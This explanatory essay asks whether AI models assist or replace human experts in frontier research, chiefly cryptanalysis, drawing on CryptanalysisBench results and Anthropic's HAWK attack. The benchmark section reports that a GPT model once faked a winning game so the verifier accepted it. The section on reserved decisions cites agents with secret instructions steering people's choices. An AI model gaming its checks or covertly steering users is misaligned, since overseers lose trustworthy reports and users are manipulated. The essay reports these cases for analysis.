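# Human experts and AI models in frontier research

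## What does it mean to say a model assists a researcher or replaces one?

Frontier research is work on questions that nobody has answered yet, such as whether a cipher has a weakness or whether a mathematical conjecture is true. Until recently, people with long training did this work. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic designs with little human direction. In October, its competitor OpenAI released more than 700 papers of AI-generated mathematics. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a professor's article for the broadcaster CNA, calls the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, and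 mathematicians will need a while to work through it.

People who look at the same results disagree about whether models now assist researchers or replace them, partly because "research" covers different activities and "assist" can mean at least two things. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, is a good field for examining the question because models have succeeded there against many kinds of target, and the people who ran them have published a fair amount about what they did themselves.

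### The research cycle

A research project is a cycle. Someone chooses a target, reads the existing work on it, comes up with ideas, and tests them with a calculation, a small experiment, or an attempted proof. If an idea survives, someone has to check it properly, judge whether it matters, and publish it. When the result is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, researchers usually disclose it first to the people who can repair it. Anthropic, for example, sent its attack on the signature scheme HAWK to the designers in June and announced it in late July. The outcome then influences the choice of the next target. Real projects also return to earlier steps. A failed test sends the researcher back to the literature, and a check can reveal that the original question was the wrong one.

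Authors divide this cycle differently depending on what they want to measure. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, divide research in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, into four stages: formulating a problem, solving it, verifying the solution, and articulating it, which means turning a machine-made argument into an account that people can understand and build on. They grade the AI's part at each stage separately because a phrase like "the AI proved the theorem" leaves out who posed the question and who checked the reasoning. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, sort AI research by type of work instead, into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making includes both choosing what to investigate and approving moves that are costly or hard to reverse.

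However research is divided into steps, a claim that a model assists or replaces a researcher needs to specify which step it is about. For example, a model can form and test all the ideas while a person still picks every target.

Several authors have built scales of autonomy that classify research by how much of the work is done by people and how much by AI. The scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, from research without AI, through human-led work with AI help and AI work that people verify, up to autonomous research. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an arrangement fairly high on its own scale, in which a person brings an idea and a plan, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) repeatedly implements, tests and records. The person still reviews intermediate results, corrects the course, verifies the output and decides what is worth publishing.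 Such scales don't show whether the work would have suffered without the person. An agent working alone may spend a week on an approach that an expert could have ruled out in one sentence, while a person who takes part in every step may have no effect on the result.

### Some terms from cryptanalysis

A primitive is a basic cryptographic building block. One example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a block cipher, which scrambles data in fixed-size blocks using a secret key. Engineers build larger systems out of primitives, so a break in one undermines every system that relies on it. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CryptanalysisBench* when explaining why they built a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models.

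Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A primitive has n bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^n operations, as defined under *security strength* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the number of operations by about 18 billion billion.

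A key recovery attack finds the secret key, which lets the attacker do whatever the key's owner can. The HAWK attack is a key recovery attack, and for a small version of the scheme it reduced the expected number of operations from 2^64 to 2^38. Attackers sometimes achieve less, such as forging one message without learning the key.

Full-strength ciphers tend to resist all attacks, so cryptanalysts also study weakened ones. AES with a 128-bit key applies the same scrambling round ten times, and a reduced-round version applies it fewer times. For five, six and seven rounds, the best earlier attacks that Fluri and colleagues cite take roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. At a billionth of a second per operation, the five-round attack would finish in less than a thousandth of a second, the six-round attack in about eighteen minutes, and the seven-round attack in about 40 trillion years. Cryptanalysts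 still count an improvement to the seven-round attack as progress, but nobody can confirm it by running the attack.

An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness. Meet-in-the-middle attacks are one example. Suppose somebody encrypts a message twice, with two different n-bit keys. Guessing both keys at once takes up to 2^(2n) attempts. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message under every possible first key, store the results in a table, then decrypt the encrypted form under every possible second key and look for a match. This takes about 2 × 2^n operations and a very large table. The new attack on seven-round AES uses a much more elaborate form of the same trade of memory for time.

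The last term, harness, means the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and sometimes other copies of itself to work with. In the HAWK project, several agents worked in one harness, where they could exchange messages, run Python code and the mathematics software Sage, and read published papers. Tian and Narayanan distinguish the harness from the short prompt and the long back-and-forth, and observe that it shifts the researcher's effort towards designing the search and the tests used to judge its output. This makes human work harder to see, because the transcript records steering (human choice or correction of a model's target, method or standard while it works) but mostly omits design done beforehand.

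### Uplift, complementarity and replacement

People use the words "assist" and "replace" to make three different claims. Uplift means that people do better with a model than without one, usually because the research cycle gets shorter. Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. Replacement means that removing the person does not make the result worse.

A little notation helps. Let H be how well the person does alone, M how well the model does alone, and T how well they do together, all on the same measure. Then:

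- uplift is T > H;
- complementarity is T > H and T > M;
- replacement is M ≥ T.

A model can provide uplift whether or not it could replace the researcher. When a researcher and a model together outperform the researcher alone, the model alone may still do worse than the pair, in which case the two are complementary. If the model alone does at least as well as the pair, the researcher is dispensable on that measure. A finding that researchers work faster with a model is consistent with both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the model alone.

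*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which calls uplift "augmentation" and complementarity "synergy", discusses an experiment that shows both situations. Crowdworkers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and bird pictures by kind, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | What holds |
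|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Uplift and replacement |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Uplift and complementarity |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and by 9 on the birds. But on the reviews, people with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, so comparing only people with and without help would wrongly make the reviews look like the better partnership. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. These are small classification tasks with systems that are weak by present standards, so we can't infer anything about cryptanalysis from the percentages. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later survey by the same authors, finds a similar pattern in experiments with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of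 the two was better alone.

A human and an AI are complementary only if each corrects the other's errors, according to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). This is a stricter condition than one side helping the other. Two parties that make the same mistakes can do little for each other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related condition from a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI. As the AI grows more capable, it can cross one threshold where it becomes good enough to help the person and another where bypassing the person gives a better result. Complementarity is possible only if the helping threshold comes first. The more the two sides' information overlaps, the closer together the thresholds are, and with enough overlap there is no level of AI capability at which the two are complementary.

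So complementarity may be temporary. The usual example is chess, which people played for a time in "centaur" teams with a computer engine. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, describes a moving boundary between tasks where the pair does best and tasks where the stronger party does at least as well alone. It advises against treating centaur chess as simply a success or a failure. A finding that a cryptographer and a model together beat either alone would likewise need to specify the date and the model used.

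Speeding up part of a research project has a limited effect, because the other steps take as long as before. Suppose forming and testing ideas takes 60% of a project's time, and a model makes that part ten times faster. The whole project then runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if ideas and tests took no time at all, the factor would only be 2.5. This is Amdahl's law, and Pistillo and colleagues use it to explain why companies feel pressure to hand models the steps that people still do. Once the other steps are fast, those steps make up most of the remaining delay. But the law covers only time, and the slowest step may also be the one where removing the person would do the most damage.

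### Two reasons why a judgement may remain human

A reserved decision is one that people keep because they have to answer for it, whether or not a model would make it better. A person might still decide which targets to pursue, or whether a result is fit to publish, for this reason, or because people make that decision better than models do.

Writers often mention ability and accountability together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists several points on which human scientists remain superior, including recognising which questions are important and moral responsibility. Anita Williams Woolley, who studies organisations at Carnegie Mellon University, wants people in human–AI teams to provide "context, judgment, and accountability". Context and judgement are abilities that a better model could match, but accountability belongs to whoever holds the responsible position,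 however well a model scores on tests.

The clearest examples of decisions reserved for humans come from AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues want these companies to disclose which decisions they will leave to humans however capable their agents become. Their candidates are approving large training runs, deploying models internally and shutting down agents. For decisions like these, uplift is the right thing to measure, meaning whether the AI improves the person's decision. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

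Papers disagree about how much a person must do to be accountable for AI-assisted research. *TRACE* (2026), a governance proposal for such research, lets researchers delegate both the production and the evaluation of work but still holds them accountable. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) sets a higher standard for scientific claims shaped by a model's output. The person who gives final approval must also be able to understand, justify and defend the claim. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) proposes that institutions specify in advance which judgements must meet that higher standard.

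The stricter position seems right when the person contributes only approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. That kind of approval is hardly a human decision, though it does establish whom to blame.

### The two camps

Those who expect replacement argue that models already do much of what only trained experts could do, and that any step of the research cycle could eventually be automated. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker writes that autonomous systems are in many cases both faster and better. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who counts on AI being inherently unable to pose problems or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading AI companies expect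 agents to run the entire AI research process without people in 2027 or 2028.

The other camp has had to change its argument. In August 2026, Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, but the results of October and November have since made that judgement out of date. The camp's remaining argument is about what research is for. Stéphane Mallat, a French mathematician quoted in Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026), calls it "completely false that we no longer need mathematicians", because he sees mathematics as how people think clearly and understand things. The professor in CNA holds that the real work is understanding why a proof succeeds and asking the right questions, which he doubts that current models can do. Terence Tao, in *Mathematics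 in the age of AI* (2026), assumes that the capabilities will arrive and asks what the goals of mathematical research are.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and measurement could settle it. The rest is about what counts as the result of research. If human understanding is part of the result, removing people from research is a loss by definition, however good the models become. This argument for keeping people is stronger in mathematics than in cryptanalysis, where a recovered key opens the same messages whether or not anyone understands how the attack found it.

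## How well do models carry over from one class of attack to another?

Recovering a key proves that a model can break one scheme, but it is weak evidence that the model could break a scheme whose different structure requires different mathematics. Human cryptanalysts usually specialise, and someone who attacks block ciphers may never have worked on a lattice-based signature. A model that performs well across classes of attack could therefore stand in for several specialists. People using a model that succeeds only where it has a textbook example would still need those specialists.

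Older tests could not show how well models carry over from one class of attack to another. Many used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which people learned to break in the nineteenth century. Others used capture-the-flag puzzles, which contain a weakness planted for the solver to find. In 2025, the best models solved a little over half of one large set of cryptographic puzzles, while human experts solved about four-fifths. The models did best when the planted weakness was well known, and they still made simple arithmetic mistakes.

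### How CryptanalysisBench works

The benchmark that Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026 uses real schemes, in which nobody planted anything. Its 191 tasks cover six families of primitives:

- block ciphers;
- hash functions, which compress a message into a short fingerprint;
- authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also reveals tampering;
- key encapsulation, which lets two parties agree on a secret key;
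- public-key encryption;
- digital signatures.

All but eight of the schemes were entries in four competitions that NIST held to choose new standards, and nearly all of those entries lost.

The first tier holds 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second holds 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack, with four exceptions. Agents try to break each of these at full strength and in up to three weakened versions, called easy, medium and hard. For most schemes, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the weakenings, such as shorter keys or fewer rounds, aiming for attacks that take between 2^30 and 2^80 operations. A separate challenge set contains production ciphers such as seven-round AES, for which the best known attacks are far too slow to run.

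An agent gets the scheme's source code, a sandboxed computer and two hours to write a script that carries out the attack without further help. The script can then run for up to two more hours. The attack counts if the script wins a security game, which is a formal test with a fixed winning condition. In a key recovery game, the script must output the secret key. In another common game, the script submits two messages, a challenger encrypts one of them, and the script must identify which one.

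In the two-message game, a script that guesses is right half the time, so a single win doesn't show that an attack works. The benchmark therefore plays 20 independent games and requires at least 17 wins, which a guesser has about a 0.13% chance of achieving. Fluri and colleagues also read the records of successful runs, where a lucky guesser would stand out. A script that is right 75% of the time fails the test more than three times in four, although cryptographers would call such an advantage a clear break.

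The challenger runs on a separate system that holds the secrets and answers only the queries the game allows. People still need to monitor this kind of automatic check. In earlier versions of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the game controller and set up a fake game that reported a win, and the verifier accepted it.

### What the models broke

Fluri and colleagues tested four closed models and one open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Each model attempted every task twice, and the table gives the percentage of tasks it broke at least once.

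| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier (known practical attack) | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Second tier, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Second tier, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Second tier, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Second tier, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

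Newer models have overtaken all five, so these figures reflect the models available in mid-2026. Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, whose model came first, though scripts are scored only on whether they win their game. No human cryptographers worked on the tasks under the same limits, so the table shows how well models do alone, but not whether a person, or a person working with a model, would have done better.

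The successes span several attack classes. All five models broke the same 24 first-tier schemes, mostly in one of three ways. Some authenticated-encryption schemes compute the tag that authenticates a message without accounting for the message's length, or process the message and its header identically. Two different inputs then get the same tag, and an attacker who has seen one can forge the other. Some hash functions have such a small or regular internal state that an attacker can find collisions (two messages with the same hash) almost directly. Some public-key schemes rest on a supposedly hard problem that reduces to linear algebra, or to a standard lattice calculation, once the agent has read the code. Four of the 24 successes exploited programming errors instead.

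The models used other textbook methods against the weakened second-tier schemes. They attacked ciphers built like AES with integral attacks, which follow the sum of a set of related inputs through several rounds. They used decoding algorithms on schemes based on error-correcting codes and equation solving on those based on systems of polynomials. For hash functions, they used birthday searches, which look for a match among many random messages. Few human cryptanalysts have worked in all of these areas.

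The models differed much more in how many attacks they finished than in which weaknesses they found. Mythos 5 broke five schemes that no other model broke, including the hash functions Boole and EnRUPT, because it wrote specialised linear algebra where other models relied on a general solver. Opus 4.8 was better at reconstructing a specific published attack, and in about 100 minutes it broke RLCE-KEM, a scheme on which Mythos 5 ran out of time.

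### The fourteen full-strength breaks

Between them, the five models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength. Only two of the 14 had a real flaw in the design.

The first is SpoC, an authenticated-encryption scheme from NIST's competition for lightweight cryptography. SpoC loads the key into an internal state, then repeatedly scrambles that state with a permutation, a fixed public operation that anyone can reverse. It normally scrambles the state once before processing any data, but the SpoC-128 variant skips this step when both the message and its accompanying header are empty. An attacker requests encryptions of an empty message and a single-block message, with suitably chosen nonces (numbers meant to make each encryption different). Together the answers reveal the whole internal state after one scrambling, and the attacker reverses the permutation to recover the 128-bit key. Earlier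 published attacks had worked only against versions with fewer steps, or against a smaller variant using large amounts of data. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, with the same two queries.

The other design flaw is in KINDI, a key encapsulation scheme from NIST's post-quantum competition. Such schemes must withstand an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts and watches how the recipient reacts. The standard defence is for the recipient to decrypt the ciphertext, encrypt the result again, and reject the message if the new ciphertext differs from the one received. This takes extra time, and KINDI's designers deliberately left it out. They justified this with a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given key. The lemma is false, because a slightly altered ciphertext may still give the same key. Mythos 5 used the scheme's published code to observe which alterations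 changed the result, and recovered the secret key from those observations.

Two more schemes had gaps in their specifications. LIMA's specification doesn't require the recipient to reject a number written in a non-standard form. The game forbids the attacker to request decryption of the challenge ciphertext, but the attacker can encode the same ciphertext as different bytes and have that decrypted. All five models exploited this. DAGS uses one hash function for three purposes, and its specification doesn't define how to keep them separate, so an implementation that follows it faithfully can leak information that was meant to stay hidden.

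The remaining ten breaks came from bugs in the submitted code. In EMBLEM, for example, a faulty sampling routine fills part of the public key with zeros, and in Twister, a pointer error makes the hash function skip blocks of the message. Correct implementations would resist all ten attacks. Fluri and colleagues kept the code as submitted because repairing every scheme would have produced programs that nobody had reviewed.

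The attacks on SpoC and KINDI required no new mathematics. A forgotten special case and a missing re-encryption check are familiar kinds of mistake, and the models recognised them in designs where nobody had reported them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) similarly describes the attack on HAWK as a more thorough application of tools researchers already had. The ability to apply known techniques across many designs is valuable for reviewing the many schemes that few experts have examined. These results are weaker evidence of how models would perform on problems where the known tools have already failed.

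### Finding the weakness and finishing the attack

On most first-tier tasks that the models failed to solve, the agent had found the right weakness before time ran out, and had often named or derived the intended attack. Sometimes it had picked a harder goal than necessary. On three schemes, Opus 4.8 tried key recovery or another demanding game, while the other models forged a message. In other runs, the agent handed the problem to a general-purpose solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, and the search never finished. On a weakened version of the cipher Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out that it needed a structural attack but went back to the solver each time.

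The gap was even wider in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which broke nine of the 49 first-tier schemes. On many of the others, it identified the exact weakness but then submitted a placeholder or a brute-force search that could never have finished.

Fluri and colleagues then reran the whole benchmark with Mythos 5, giving it sixteen hours per task instead of two. It broke 47 of the 49 first-tier schemes, up from 42. In the second tier, counting each version of a scheme separately, its successes rose from 119 to 164. It succeeded on 57 tasks it had failed before and, by chance, failed on 12 it had solved. In about 49 of the 57, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. On a scheme called DME, for example, it had derived a formula that undoes the encryption but ran out of time to program it. The finished attack takes seconds. Mythos 5 also broke SIKE, after 8.9 hours, by implementing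 a published attack. SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum process before researchers broke it.

In these runs, the agents had the idea but lacked a working program, which is almost the reverse of the common belief that people supply the insight and machines do the laborious work. Fluri and colleagues suggest that modest human help at the final stage could take results well beyond what they measured. The expert would then be finishing the model's code, which is not the role most cryptographers expect to keep. That role may also be short-lived, since much of the gap closed when the model had more time.

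Finding the right weakness in this benchmark takes less insight than in open research. Someone had already found a weakness in every first-tier scheme, and the agents were also told that an efficient attack existed for every task. A cryptanalyst working on a new scheme has no such assurance and has to decide how long to keep looking. Choosing an easy forgery over a hard key recovery also takes judgement, and when agents chose wrongly, an experienced colleague could have corrected them in a sentence. When Fluri and colleagues gave agents the published attack paper, it helped mainly by redirecting them in this way.

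The benchmark undermines the broad claim that models can't come up with the key idea. It doesn't show whether they can judge which idea is worth pursuing, or invent a method when the familiar ones aren't good enough.

### Recall and rediscovery

A model that breaks an old scheme may have worked out the attack from the code or remembered it from a paper in its training data. Only working it out is good evidence that the model would be able to break a new scheme. Fluri and colleagues forbade the agents to search for known attacks and found no such searches in the records, but the agents could still have remembered attacks from their training data.

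In some runs, models clearly recalled a known attack. FEAL-4 is a cipher that students attack when they learn differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a small difference between two inputs affects the outputs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 recognised it at once, and Mythos 5 named the exact difference to exploit before writing any code. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 mentioned no known attack, but translated the cipher into a system of constraints and had a solver find the key. Sonnet 5 remembered the textbook attack but chose to use a solver.

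Other cases are hard to classify because the instructions told agents not to recall solutions and to work from first principles. On the scheme TRIAD, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed and added, "But I must work from first principles." A remembered attack could therefore appear in the record as a new derivation, so the share of first-tier successes that were genuine rediscoveries is unknown.

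To get around this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme that won a place in South Korea's post-quantum competition. Researchers published an efficient attack on its core function, AIM2, in May 2026, after the training cutoff of every tested model. The attack works when the function is misused by combining one secret with many different public values (IVs). Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the problem is harder with fewer IVs.

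The published paper contains two methods. The first, linearisation, treats each product of unknowns as a new unknown, so that with enough equations the system becomes linear. It needs about 109 IVs and 23 minutes. The second, which is the paper's main contribution, is an elimination method that reduces the equations to a single polynomial in the secret. It takes less than a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11.

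Six models, the five above and the older Claude Opus 4.7, tried the problem with different numbers of IVs:

| IVs available | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (about 256 usable) | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 150 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

Extra IVs can't make the problem harder, because an attacker can ignore them. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 IVs but failed with an unlimited supply, so the difference must come from variation between individual runs, and the ranking of models here means little. The methods they used are more informative. Every success used some form of linearisation. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 improved on the published version by combining pairs of equations so that the secret cancels out. This trick, which is not in the paper, reduced the requirement to about 24 IVs. But no model found the elimination method,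 even when IVs were plentiful and it was the most efficient attack. Several started in its direction, and GLM-5.2 identified the obstacle that the method was designed to overcome, but then stopped.

In one run with unlimited IVs, recalled knowledge hurt Opus 4.7's attempt. It cited the complexity of textbook attacks on AIM and abandoned the linearisation that Opus 4.8 then used successfully.

AIMer is a single scheme, and two hours is a short time to reinvent the central idea of a research paper. Still, it is the cleanest test in the benchmark. The models reasoned about an unfamiliar problem and improved a standard technique, but stopped where they needed a new one.

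### From weakened to full-strength schemes

Success also falls as schemes get stronger. Mythos 5 broke 35.7% of the easy versions and 8.9% of the full schemes. Even these figures overstate its ability, because they include breaks that relied on coding errors or on faults that the weakening introduced. In one weakened version of Twister, the hash function never reads the later words of the message, so changing them doesn't change the fingerprint. If we count only attacks on the design itself, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes in their easy versions, about eight in their hard versions and two at full strength. The other models each broke between 13 and 21 easy versions and about one hard version.

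A failure to generalise does not explain all of this decline. Many of the full schemes may have no practical attack, and even a perfect cryptanalyst would score zero on those. Attacks on weakened schemes often depend on the parameter that was reduced, so nobody expects them to work on the original. With sixteen hours per task, Mythos 5 could break nine more full-strength schemes, but mostly through defects in the code.

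The benchmark also gives no credit for improving an attack that is still too slow to run, because a script has to finish within the time limit to win its game. Fluri and colleagues propose stating the games in a proof language so that such improvements could count. An agent could then prove that an attack works without running it.

### Other ciphers and newer models

After Mythos Preview's work on HAWK and AES, Anthropic had it attack more targets outside the benchmark. The strongest resulting attack is on LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical key recovery attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds, for which published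 attacks need more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions. The gains were less than tenfold against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

These designs have little in common. LEA and Salsa20 mix data with addition, rotation and exclusive-or, Serpent uses substitution tables, and Poseidon works with arithmetic on large numbers. That is some evidence of breadth, but Anthropic called the results preliminary and did not say how many ciphers the model had found nothing on. The LEA attack is the best established, because anyone with the code can test whether it recovers a randomly chosen key. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using GPT-5.6 also attacked HAWK, by a different mathematical route.

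Cryptography Engineering predicts that models will make more progress against public-key schemes than against symmetric ciphers such as AES. Public-key schemes need a mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut, and few people have studied the newer ones closely, while designers can make symmetric ciphers as messy as they like. The 14 full-strength breaks give this prediction limited support. Ten were of public-key schemes, which make up only a third of the benchmark, but seven of those ten exploited coding errors unrelated to mathematical structure. The results on LEA and Serpent show that models can also make large gains against symmetric ciphers, although both ciphers have many rounds to spare.

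*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia et al., November 2026), a report by a team led from Tsinghua University, provides more recent evidence. The team used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and several open-weight ones, to obtain 13 results that anyone can check by running a short program. The models cost less than $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. Eight results concern Keccak, the design behind the hash standard SHA-3, and five concern hash functions built from AES. Keccak has no key and works on individual bits, while AES works on bytes and has a complicated key schedule, so succeeding on both required more than reusing one attack.

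One result is a collision for a six-round version of Keccak, a public challenge that had been unsolved since 2011. The attack takes about 2^49 steps, compared with about 2^80 for a search through random messages. Another result is an attack on seven-round AES used as a hash function, in a setting where the attacker may choose the starting value. It takes about 2^32 operations, down from 2^56 for the best earlier attack in that setting, and it produced a collision on a laptop. Neither attack breaks full Keccak, which has 24 rounds, or full AES, which has ten.

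In July, agents often had the right attack but couldn't finish it. In November, they wrote and tuned the code for each attack, down to the instructions of particular processors. Better models are probably part of the reason, but Liu and colleagues also used a harness with separate agents for theory, engineering and checking, and they set no two-hour limit. Because they chose which results to report, their 13 successes don't show how often the agents succeed. They consider several of the techniques new to these primitives, but place all of them within established families such as differential and meet-in-the-middle attacks.

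The failures they describe also differ from July's. Without human help, models either made subtle errors in long derivations or abandoned routes because the literature described them as blocked. Liu and colleagues addressed the first problem with checking agents that had to rebuild each claim from scratch. The second nearly ended the search for the Keccak collision, because the model had concluded that six rounds were out of reach. After a person falsely told it that someone had already broken six rounds, the model dropped an assumption about the symmetry of the input and found the attack.

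## Who did what in the attacks on HAWK and AES?

In CryptanalysisBench, the agent works without help once a run starts, but people took part in the two attacks that Anthropic announced in July 2026. Anthropic has published enough detail to trace most of the steps to a person or to the model. One researcher worked with Claude Mythos Preview on the signature scheme HAWK, and another built the harness in which the model attacked seven-round AES. Each project used about $100,000 of model time.

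### The problem behind HAWK

A lattice is a repeating grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles but in hundreds of dimensions. The same grid can be described by short steps between points (a tidy description) or by long steps that reach exactly the same points (a scrambled one). The *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that scrambling a tidy description is easy, but cryptographers think recovering one is enormously hard. HAWK's secret key is a tidy description. Its public key gives the lengths of the secret steps and the angles between them, but not their directions.

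The grid is the simplest there is, the set of points with whole-number coordinates. It has a huge number of symmetries, called automorphisms, which move the grid onto itself without changing any distance. Swapping the two axes on squared paper is one example. But an attacker who has only the public key can't see the axes, and so can write down only a few trivial automorphisms that follow from HAWK's construction.

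In *HAWK*, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) worked out what an attacker could do with a nontrivial automorphism. It would reduce key recovery to a similar problem in a lattice with at most half as many dimensions, which would halve HAWK's bits of security. They did not have such an automorphism, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they said their result did not affect HAWK at the time.

In slides for a talk on the theorem, Pulles wrote that HAWK had already "dodged two bullets". One known algorithm solves the corresponding problem for lattices of rank one over the underlying number system, but HAWK's lattice has rank two. Others handle rank two, but only if the number system has a real embedding, a way of treating its elements as ordinary real numbers, and HAWK's number system has none.

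By 2026, human specialists had proved that a certain object would weaken HAWK, but nobody had found it. In its report on the second round of the competition, NIST had also asked for more analysis of this problem and noted that earlier techniques appeared not to apply.

### The missing symmetry

In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis describe how the attack finds one. HAWK's secret key is a two-by-two matrix B. Each entry is a polynomial in ζ with n whole-number coefficients, where n is 256, 512 or 1,024 depending on the version. Let τ be the operation that replaces ζ with −ζ, which flips the sign of every odd-power coefficient. Applying τ to B gives a second matrix, τ(B), and the attack looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how the two matrices differ.

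1. V satisfies two linear conditions, and the attacker can compute their coefficients from the public key. The matrices that satisfy both conditions form a lattice of n dimensions, half as many as HAWK's own. V is one of its shortest vectors.
2. The attacker finds the shortest vectors in this lattice. An algorithm that Léo Ducas published in 2023 does so by repeatedly solving a shortest-vector problem in only n/2 + 1 dimensions. His proof doesn't cover this lattice, so the paper supplies a new one.
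3. A parity test picks out V and −V from the candidates. V gives the attacker a nontrivial automorphism. Van Gent and Pulles's method, with another run of Ducas's algorithm, then turns it into a working key.

Earlier work on such lattices relied on complex conjugation rather than τ. With conjugation, the first step gives a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions instead of n, and the attack loses much of its advantage.

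Finding the shortest vector in a lattice of β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) operations by the usual estimate, so the number of dimensions largely determines the cost:

| Version | Dimensions before | Dimensions after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^62 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The first row gives the work needed for one shortest-vector search, and the other two count the logic gates in a whole attack. Anthropic's announcement gives the earlier figure for HAWK-256 as 2^64. HAWK's designers offered HAWK-256 as a challenge for cryptanalysts and proposed only the two larger versions for use. Attacking those versions still takes far too much computation to be practical.

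Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The proven amount of work needed to attack the larger versions falls by less, from 150 bits to 108 and from 288 to 182, because the proof assumes a worst-case number of searches. Straznickas and Weis also give unproven estimates of about 2^81 and 2^147, which come close to halving the number of bits.

The attack on HAWK-256 has been carried out in practice. The released program recovered the secret keys for two public keys in a few hours each on one 96-core server, and HAWK's own reference software accepted the resulting signatures.

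### The people and agents on the HAWK project

The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic describes the operator's input as mostly project management, such as advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. The agents read the literature, did the mathematics, ran the experiments and built the program that checks the attack from start to finish. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

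The central idea was almost abandoned. Two agents, both copies of the same model, were investigating it, and the first rejected it as infeasible. The second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages, both agreed that they had an attack. A colleague in a human research group might have rescued the idea in the same way, which suggests that another copy of the same model can provide some of the benefit of a second opinion.

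Straznickas and Weis describe their contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the directing mattered, because Anthropic summarises the operator's instructions without quoting them, and advice about which ideas to keep track of could amount to advice about which to pursue. Anthropic also doesn't say who chose HAWK as the target.

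The project's only clear use of experts' work was of their publications. Van Gent and Pulles had shown what to look for, and Ducas had provided the algorithm that makes finding it worthwhile. The cryptographer Matthew Green therefore sees the attack as a thorough use of known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. He expects AI to excel at this kind of work. He also asked Claude for its opinion, and it called the result "a little embarrassing for the field" because none of the ingredients were exotic.

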